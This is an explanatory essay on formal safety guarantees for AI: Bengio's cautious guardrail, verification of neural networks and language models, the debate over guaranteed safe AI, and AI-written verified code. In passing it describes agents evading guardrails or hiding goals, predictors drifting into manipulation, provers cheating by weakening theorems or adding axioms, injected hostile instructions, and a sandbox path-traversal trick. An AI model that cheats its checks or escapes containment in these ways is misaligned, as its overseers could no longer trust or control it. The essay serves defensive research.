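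The cautious rule depends heavily on α. Suppose both theories started with a probability of 0.5 and α is 0.02. The second theory then counts as plausible, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − 0.02/0.5, or 96 per cent. If α were 0.15, the second theory would drop out and the guardrail would report a risk of only 0.001. In practice there would be far more than two theories. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, a 95 per cent guarantee would need an α below one in 20 million, and almost any far-fetched theory that predicts a disaster could then block an action.

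Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in 2024 on a game with ten slot machines and a hidden pattern of rewards. A machine exploded if it paid out too much, so seeking high rewards put the agent at risk. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is 1/1,024 or more. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

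The game also showed that limiting the risk of each action can still leave the overall risk high. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold was 0.1. An agent that takes a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 turns has a 93 per cent chance of dying. With the threshold of 0.05 from the folder example, the chance could still be 72 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a million actions, the guardrail would need a threshold of about one in 100 million, which is close to the targets for jet engines. Such a threshold would be meaningful only if a neural network could estimate probabilities extremely accurately.

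### What researchers have built and tested

Researchers have developed the theory further but have not yet shown a complete Scientist AI in use. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, describes a new paper as a formal safety case. That paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), addresses the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor with goals of its own. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its probability of causing a certain kind of harm exceeds a set limit. Under stated assumptions, they prove that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

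The idea is that a disaster would require many answers to be wrong in a coordinated way. In a much simplified example, 30 particular answers would all have to understate the risk, and each does so independently half the time. All 30 would do so about once in a billion attempts. But if one shared error could produce all 30 wrong answers, the probability would be far higher. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this assumption, but it would have to be tested for a real system. Training must also never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, since that could push it towards manipulation.

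The 2026 theorem does not replace the one from 2024. It measures harm by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the data, so it offers no protection if the data do not reveal a hazard. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The new guardrail blocks an answer if giving it raises the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. In the folder example, this rule would use the average risk of 0.0209 instead of the worst plausible risk of 0.2.

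The method also lacks a key component, the software that would sort statements into facts and claims that somebody made before training begins. The paper lists requirements for this software but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero's more immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

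*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail of roughly this kind, using an ordinary language model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action and block it if they looked unsafe. In digital office tasks, all four agents' safety scores rose by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for one agent but fell for the other three. With the guardrail, the system also processed about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

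The predictions became less reliable further into the future, which is where slow-building harms would appear. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. The experiment did not test the Scientist AI, whose probabilities would come from a different kind of training. But the results are still a warning for the short-term plan, which also starts from existing language models.

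### Objections and replies

The true theory may not be on the list, because no list of theories that a computer can handle will include a complete and correct description of the world. Bengio and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024 and suggested looking for limits that need only partial explanations, such as a cautious account of how one action could go wrong. They also noted that with independent data, the probabilities concentrate on the theories that fit the data best, even if none is exactly true. But this doesn't make the limit on harm valid, because a theory can fit past data well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

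A real guardrail would also only approximate the probabilities. An agent under pressure to finish its task may find an action that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, just as attackers find prompts that get past a filter. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, should spend extra computing time on suspicious cases, and should reject questions based on contradictory or wildly improbable premises. These precautions are sensible, but none comes with a numerical limit on the risk. They also state that more research is needed to establish whether such a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. The guarantee the Consensus mentions for this guardrail therefore applies to an idealised calculation, and nobody has shown that it holds for a trained system.

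Some critics doubt that a powerful predictor would remain free of goals. Its answers influence people, and a prediction about an election could be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues would keep the training separate from events in the world, erase the system's memory between questions, and ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. They add that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and the system favours short theories: ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the start. This argument is persuasive if hidden goals are just an unnecessary addition, but less so if a theory that includes goals is a compact way to explain human behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

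People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a clever agent would do next and acting on each answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the Scientist AI to check the first one's answers, and accept that laws and treaties would also be needed. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. Independent verification is probably more useful than a second copy, because two copies of one predictor tend to make the same mistakes.

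## Can a frontier model itself be verified?

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both describe strong assurance about frontier models as out of reach for now, and research on verifying neural networks supports this view. By autumn 2026, researchers could prove exact claims about image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Their results on language models were much narrower, covering either the possible answers to one prompt or parts of a small, old model under slight changes to its input. Faster computers and better mathematics may extend these proofs. But a proof also needs an exact statement of what the model must never do, and nobody has written one for the harms that worry people most.

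### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A tester runs a network on one input at a time, while a verifier starts with a range for each input variable and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. The simplest way to do this is *interval propagation*.

A typical layer has two steps. First, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, together with a constant *b*. Then it applies a function such as a *ReLU*, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. If input x_j lies between l_j and u_j and has weight w_j, the sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom:

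upper bound = b + (sum of w_j × u_j over positive weights) + (sum of w_j × l_j over negative weights).

Swapping l_j and u_j gives the lower bound. A ReLU then turns a range from *l* to *u* into a range from max(0, *l*) to max(0, *u*).

Suppose the water tank has two level sensors with readings *a* and *b*, each from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a small network reports how far apart they are:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), y = h₁ + h₂.

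At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so *y* is the gap between the readings and never exceeds 1. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation finds that a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the claim because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1.

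*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, at each step of such methods, the calculated set must contain every value the network could produce. The network is therefore safe if the whole set is safe. But if part of the set is unsafe, as here, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the values in that part.

The bounds tend to get looser with depth. Suppose further layers carry *y* forward as two equal copies, *p* and *q*, and each layer replaces them with ReLU(2p − q) and ReLU(2q − p). Neither value changes, because *p* equals *q*, but interval propagation treats them as independent. Starting with bounds of 0 and 2 for both, it calculates that 2p − q could be as high as 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. The next layer raises the upper bound to 8, and after ten such layers it is 2,048, although the true maximum is still 1. This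 network is contrived, but trained networks also contain many neurons whose values depend on each other.

More precise methods keep track of some of these links. A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a central value plus error terms that several quantities can share. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) starts an example with two inputs like the sensor readings, a = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. A zonotope can represent sums exactly, but not the bend in a ReLU, so the verifier encloses the bend between two parallel lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The inputs to h₁ and h₂ always add up to 0, so the two lower lines add up to 0 and the two upper lines to 1, which proves that *y* never exceeds 1. The extra layers add no imprecision because the zonotope has the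 same expression for *p* and *q*.

That example is unusually favorable, because each neuron whose input could be positive or negative normally adds its own error term, and in a large network these terms add up. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) also lists polyhedra, which can describe the possible values even more closely but take more computing time.

An exact verifier avoids the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. If *a* is at least *b*, then h₂ is 0 and *y* is a − b, which is at most 1. If *a* is smaller, the same argument applies with *a* and *b* swapped. Two cases are enough here, but each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Modern tools therefore calculate a bound for each case and split a case further only if its bound is too loose.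 This method is called *branch and bound*.

Branch and bound often works well, but probably no method can be both exact and fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test networks that shows why. Each network encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables and can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always exact and fast would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the set, within about 100 seconds each, so the theoretical worst case doesn't rule out success on particular networks.

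### The verification competition

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on the same tasks, using hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 sets of tasks in its main track. The July 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with a more precise method related to interval propagation.

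The table gives the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Claim to prove | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice on turning has a required property throughout a range of flight situations | 116 seconds | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 20 seconds | 418 proved and 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
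| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | An image keeps its label if every pixel changes slightly | 480 seconds | None proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 100 seconds | 127 proved and 33 refuted, of 200 |
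| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | A photograph keeps its label if chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 proved, of 18 |

The collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons, so there could in theory have been 2^300 cases to check, yet three tools settled all 186 claims. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods of this kind had by then reached networks with up to a million neurons, and most of the research was about small changes to images. Roughly half of the 2026 task sets still concern images, but others cover power grids, aircraft maintenance and databases.

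However, each proof about the largest network covers only one photograph and a limited set of changes to it. The network might still mislabel a rotated copy or another photograph of the same object. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The winner proved every claim about VGG-16 but only 123 of 200 about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller, and today's language models are transformers. The comparison is a little unfair because the people who set the transformer task had removed the claims that were easy to prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose verifiers that give false proofs, because it contains few claims known to be false. ACT also had ten answers elsewhere marked as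 incorrect, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Eight of the 13 tools, including ACT and the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs when an output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, people who rely on a result have to trust a large and complicated verifier.

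### Proofs about language models

The safeNLP classifiers are the closest the competition comes to a chatbot. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof covers a box around paraphrases that researchers had generated, so it may not cover a new one. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no real sentence produces.

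Verifying the language model itself is harder, partly because of a component called *attention*. For each word, an attention head assigns weights to the words in the text to determine how much information to take from each. These weights are hard to bound because they depend on products of uncertain quantities, but they always add up to 1, which a verifier can use to narrow their ranges. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights. The first is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't show that the first is larger. But since the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first word therefore always gets the most attention, by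 at least 0.2.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) went further in *Vertex-Softmax* and found the tightest possible bound given the ranges of the scores used to compute the attention weights. They demonstrated it on attention models for small images, such as handwritten digits, not on a language model.

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They tried to prove that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. They did not prove anything about the safety of the model's answers. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that appear to detect repeated words, and Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts that repeat a name to test them. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one prompt.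 This difference is useful to people who study how the model works, because the two heads had looked alike.

The changes were tiny. The researchers estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different *token* (a word or part of a word), so a certificate at this scale doesn't show what happens when a user replaces even one word. At 0.002, both heads that detect repetition failed, although two other heads still passed together on 54 of the 60 prompts. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41 per cent of cases, although as many as 91 per cent might be stable, based on a search for counterexamples. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate one source of error by sampling and add a safety margin, so those results are weaker than a full proof.

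Researchers have also tried to cover real changes of wording. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims to find the largest region around an input in which the transformer's behaviour stays the same, so that swapping in a synonym inside the region cannot change it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff built regions that contain each word's synonyms and everything in between. They used these regions to check the simplified networks that interpretability researchers often study in place of parts of a language model, and showed that these networks can be misleading. In one example, a simplified network's most active features indicated that a request was about growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they indicated workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on that network would have let the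 reworded request through.

Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the output of a stand-in for part of GPT-2 can differ from the output of the part it imitates. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when synonyms were substituted. GPT-2 itself is part of the problem, because its prediction of the next word changed in 21 per cent of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. They also had to verify each layer separately, because the tools "do not scale yet to the full model". Nobody has shown that these separate results together amount to a proof about the complete model.

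### Bounding the answers to one prompt

A different approach already works on much larger models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that a model's answer to a fixed prompt meets a given rule. It tests five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language.

BEAVER uses the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token. It explores the most likely beginning of an answer first, and keeps running totals of the probability of answers that follow the rule, answers that break it, and answers it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a customer's email address. After some exploration, complete refusals have a total probability of 0.6, complete leaks have 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 is unexplored. The probability of a safe answer must then be between 0.6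 and 0.85. If the developer requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. More exploration can only narrow the range, so the result is valid whenever the user stops.

The method can handle 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the model, not analyse its weights. The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. If no token in a 200-token answer has a probability above 0.9, each complete answer has a probability of at most 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. To account for even a tenth of the total probability, a verifier would have to examine more than 100 million complete answers. It can check fewer answers in full if a forbidden word is enough to reject an answer as soon as it appears, but it still has to reach the end of an answer before approving it.

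BEAVER has worked best at showing that models are unsafe. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method did. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested it on random samples of hostile instructions added to a request. For every task and model, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such instructions made the model risky. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare harmful outputs, which a tester could easily miss.

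Results like these can help a developer decide whether to release a model. But they cover only one prompt at a time or a defined population of prompts, and an attacker can choose a prompt outside that population. The methods for GPT-2, by contrast, cover a range of inputs but prove only a narrow fact about the model's inner workings. To show that a frontier model is safe, a verifier would have to cover every prompt and every answer together.

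### The missing definition

Suppose developers had a perfect prover that could instantly settle any exact question about any model. They still couldn't use it to determine whether a model ever helps a user build a weapon, because nobody has a formal definition of "does not help build a weapon" that covers all text.

One way round this is to define harmful output as whatever a program flags. Wadhwa and colleagues use the checkers from existing benchmarks, which range from searches for particular strings to trained classifiers. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are only relative to the checker. Even the security of computer code is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine it correctly in every case. If the checker misses a dangerous recipe, a proof that the model never produces a forbidden answer doesn't rule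 out that recipe. Training the model until it passes could make things worse, by favouring harmful answers that the checker misses.

Another way is to define harm by its effects, but those effects depend on the reader. A paragraph about growing microbes could help a brewer, a medical student or a terrorist, and whether it helps the terrorist depends on what he already knows. He could also spread his questions over ten conversations so that no single answer looks dangerous. A rule that judges each answer separately would miss this, and a rule against any text that might help anyone build a weapon would ban most chemistry lessons.

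Scale and specification are separate obstacles, as four examples show.

| Claim | Does it have an exact definition? | Could present tools prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft network gives the required advice throughout a range of flight situations | Yes | Yes, for small networks |
| A frontier model never prints one particular card number, whatever the prompt | Yes | No |
| A small classifier recognises every request for medical advice | No, only approximations such as boxes around paraphrases | Yes, for the approximations |
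| A frontier model never helps anyone build a weapon | No | No |

Better verifiers could eventually settle the claim about the card number, or a developer could filter the model's output instead. Verifiers could not settle the claim about weapons until people agreed on what it meant. Developers can still choose narrower rules that cover some of the danger, as they do for ordinary software. They then need to tell the public which rules they proved the model follows, because "verified safe" would suggest they had proved far more.

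### The sceptics' objections and the replies

Most advocates of formal guarantees don't propose to verify today's frontier models. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a verifier check a system's actions against a world model. Two of those colleagues, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argued in 2023 that advanced AI could help turn what a network has learned into code that people can verify. Sceptics doubt that these designs would avoid the problems of scale and specification. Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive criticisms she knows of.

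Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. He writes that engineers have understood this limitation for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed it. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a cautious world model, like the one that allowed for a 4-litre sensor error, doesn't need to be complete or exact. But it must still be precise enough to prove something. One critic, whose words appear in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the idea of building such models "risible". That is too sweeping, since engineers already build them for machines and electricity grids, but it may well be right about an AI system that can act anywhere in society. A perfect prover wouldn't help, because its proofs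 would still assume that the model is correct.

Dickson adds that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Small errors can grow quickly, much as the bounds did in the ten-layer network. If an error in a forecast doubles every hour, an initial error of 0.01 degrees exceeds 10 degrees after ten hours. The world model can include a range of starting conditions, but then the range of forecasts grows too. Dalrymple's programme dealt with this by choosing problems that aren't very sensitive to their starting conditions. That approach doesn't help with more sensitive problems, and a more powerful prover wouldn't change this.

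A third objection is that advocates promise too much. Dickson wrote that most of them expect proofs that can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the position paper, where the specification may allow a small probability of harm. The paper does accept upper limits on risk as well as absolute proofs. However, a limit of one in a million still requires evidence that the probabilities in the world model are correct, so his reply weakens the first two objections but doesn't remove them.

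In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticises proposals that depend on predicting biology. He compares what they demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know the function of much of the RNA in the human body. The DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens largely avoids his objection, because checking an order against a list doesn't require predicting what an unknown sequence would do in the body. Better provers would not supply the biological knowledge needed to deal with dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

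People are at least as hard to model as cells. In a passage that a commenter quotes from her reply, Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, because they could understand and exploit human psychology. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the critic asked how anyone could build a cautious but usable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The critic also asked how much valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with outputs that a program can verify. This is the strongest objection to guarantees for general-purpose AI. Restricting the system in this way is sensible for designing a computer chip, where people need only the finished design, but it would rule out most of what people now use chatbots for, even with a perfect prover.

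The objection about cost depends much more on present tools. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a company which gave up generally capable AI in favour of verified tools would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to make verification much cheaper, and some early evidence suggests that AI can at least help build verifiers. Two researchers had Claude write the code for Vibecheck over two months. The tool came second in the 2026 competition, and none of its answers in the main track counted as incorrect. Cheaper verification would not, however, reduce the commercial disadvantage of selling a less versatile product.

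Monitoring a system after release is useful even with a formal guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while its model of the world is accurate, and a monitor can check whether it still is. Another criticism, that the advocates' monitoring plans would be pointless if they had a guarantee, is therefore weak.

Some advocates go further and argue that proof is possible in principle for any system that is actually safe. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, under which whatever follows logically from a set of axioms can be proved from them. For a computer with a limited input, the proof could consist of checking every input in turn. But there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 words, so such a proof could be far too long for any computer to write down. A shorter one may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a claim like "never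 helps build a weapon" until someone has defined that claim exactly.

The two sides are closest to agreement on ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified programs, though he doesn't consider this a substitute for AI safety work. A commenter on Ammann's reply thinks most of the plan is too immature to be useful soon, but makes an exception for improving software security. Programs are a more promising target than frontier models because engineers can often say exactly what a program should do and can design it to be easy to verify.

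## Proofs about the software around a model

By October 2026, AI systems could write machine-checked proofs about short programs for about a dollar each, if given a correct specification. The Singapore Consensus's judgement that formal methods are not yet practical therefore looks outdated for small programs, though not for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues, like Song and colleagues in 2025, name three kinds of software that proofs could cover: code written by AI, the scaffolding that gives a model its tools and permissions, and the measures that contain the model.

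### A precise property for each target

The software around a model is easier to verify than the model itself because it consists of ordinary programs. Every instruction in them has an exact meaning, and engineers can rewrite them if a proof fails. A proof about scaffolding can also hold no matter what the model outputs.

| Target | A property that someone could prove |
|---|---|
| AI-written code | For every 32-bit whole number, the function returns the number with its digits reversed, or 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits |
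| Scaffolding | No tool call can write outside the folder /work |
| Containment | A program in the sandbox never has a permission that the agent lacks |

A careless programmer might try to enforce the folder property by allowing every address that begins with /work/. But /work/../private/keys begins that way, and the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file would end up in /private. Anyone who tried to prove the property would get stuck on this case and discover the mistake.

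A better tool works out the real destination first. It reads the address one part at a time, adds each ordinary name to a list, and removes the last name when it meets two dots. For the address above, the list ends as "private, keys", which doesn't start with "work", so the tool refuses to write. The proof must also account for links, which are entries in a folder that point somewhere else. Because the property covers every tool call, every tool needs the check. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands could use one to write to /private.

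The containment property comes from *ClawLess* (2026), which gives a slightly longer version:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor).

Here P is the set of permissions over an item *e*, such as a script or a password. The sandbox may have only permissions that the agent also has, and the agent may have only permissions that its monitor also has. An automatic solver checks a developer's settings against rules like this one. For example, if the developer lets the agent itself run a script from the internet, the solver reports that such scripts may run only in the sandbox.

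### The model proposes and the checker decides

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the code, the specification and the proof. In Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), whoever writes the program adds hints, such as invariants, and a solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the writer gives a more explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

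Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe how a language model works with such a checker. They work for Asymptotic and were testing the company's own tool. One of their examples is the digit-reversing function in the table. It repeatedly takes the last digit off one number, *cur*, and attaches it to the end of another, *res*. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321).

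The tool first translates the code and specification into Lean and turns the specification into a theorem. The specification defines the right answer with a function R(cur, res), which reverses digits without a 32-bit limit and returns 0 if the result grows too large. The tool then tries to prove the theorem with a fixed set of automatic methods. If they fail, an AI agent submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises, up to 40 times.

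Here the agent was Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and the main step was to find an invariant. It noticed that R(cur, res) never changes:

R(123, 0) = R(12, 3) = R(1, 32) = R(0, 321) = 321.

Once *cur* reaches 0, R returns *res*, so the program's answer must be right. The proof took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean, and passed on the third official check.

Nobody has to trust the model here, because Lean rejects a faulty proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But the agent must not be able to change what it has to prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to cheat, such as weakening the theorem, leaving a gap in the proof or adding a convenient axiom. The paper's system, like Asymptotic's, freezes the theorem and allows only approved axioms. The guarantee then depends on the frozen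 theorem, the approved axioms and Lean's kernel.

### Why the specification needs trust

The checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even when the list is 5, 3, 7 and the correct answer is 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number on the list isn't enough either, because the program could return a billion. The specification must also require that the result be on the list.

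Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first of these faulty specifications in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reran an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 to make ten attempts at each of 164 simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had checked that these programs would finish running, among other things, but not that their answers were right in general.

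Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. Another 3.4 per cent had a postcondition without such a reference, and some of those may have been good, so the first figure may slightly understate how many programs had a good postcondition. The low rate can't be attributed to the model, because the example in its instructions had no postcondition. The result shows that headline figures can mislead, but it doesn't measure how well models write specifications.

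Vempaty and colleagues also have their own method, which requires the reference. Even with the reference, 11 per cent of the method's verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15 per cent on another. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, although faults in the tests or in the translation to Rust could explain some failures.

One remedy is to test the specification by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. VeriContest, the benchmark that Asymptotic used, includes such tests. They are useful even when there is a proof, but they catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

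### The benchmarks

A year earlier, Lean had been the hardest of the three languages for AI. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received specifications and had to write both the code and the proof. Together, the models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone solved 31 per cent of the 2,166 Verus tasks.

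| Tasks | Language | What the AI had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Dafny | Code and proof | 82.2% for all models combined |
| Vericoding, September 2025: 2,166 tasks | Verus | Code and proof | 44% for all models combined |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Lean | Code and proof | 26.8% for all models combined |
| HumanEval, 2026: 164 tasks, ten attempts each | Dafny | Code that passes the verifier | 99.1%, mostly without a postcondition |
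| VeriContest, May 2026: 946 problems | Verus | Proof, in one attempt | 13.95% for GPT-5.5, the best model |
| VeriContest, October 2026: the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs | Verus | Proof, in up to ten attempts | 49 of 50 |
| VeriContest, October 2026: 1,325 theorems from 1,007 problems | Lean | Proof, in up to 40 attempts | All |
| VERINA, October 2026: 189 tasks | Lean | Proof or disproof | All |
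| AEGIS, October 2026: 2,000 statements | Lean | Proof within 30 minutes | 1,054, or 52.7% |

The rise on VeriContest from 14 per cent to 100 per cent overstates how much the models improved in five months. Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model, gave it tools and error messages, and let it try again. On the benchmark's own Verus task, which is a fairer comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 18 of the 50 longest problems (36 per cent) at its first attempt. That is still a large improvement, although the model's training data may have included the published Verus proofs. The data could not have included Lean proofs of these theorems, because none existed.

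The low cost matters as much as the success rate. The full Lean run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. Smaller models are also catching up. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50.

The specifications are again the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers had to restate all 1,007 in a form their tool could use, and tests confirmed 658 of them. For 178 of the rest, they reviewed only a sample of 40. They found no errors in it, and software did most of the restating, so serious mistakes are unlikely to be common, though Lean would not have detected any.

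The AEGIS benchmark is a useful check on the perfect scores. Ganguly and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built it because their prover could already solve almost all the problems in the older benchmarks. Its statements concern translated Rust programs, where numbers have a fixed size and any step may fail. For instance, a program may find the midpoint of two positions by adding them and dividing by two. This always works in school arithmetic, but two positions of 1.5 billion add up to 3 billion, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number. A proof has to rule out every such failure. The prover's score of 52.7 per cent may understate its ability, since the researchers deliberately generated some false statements, which cannot be proved.

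AI is further along in formal mathematics. The same prover, built on a commercial Anthropic model with no extra training, proved 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a university mathematics competition. It also proved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the hardest proofs needed more than 300 agents working on separate parts. These scores are a poor guide to how much everyday software AI could verify, because competition problems state exactly what to prove and most software has no such statement.

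### Checking what an agent does

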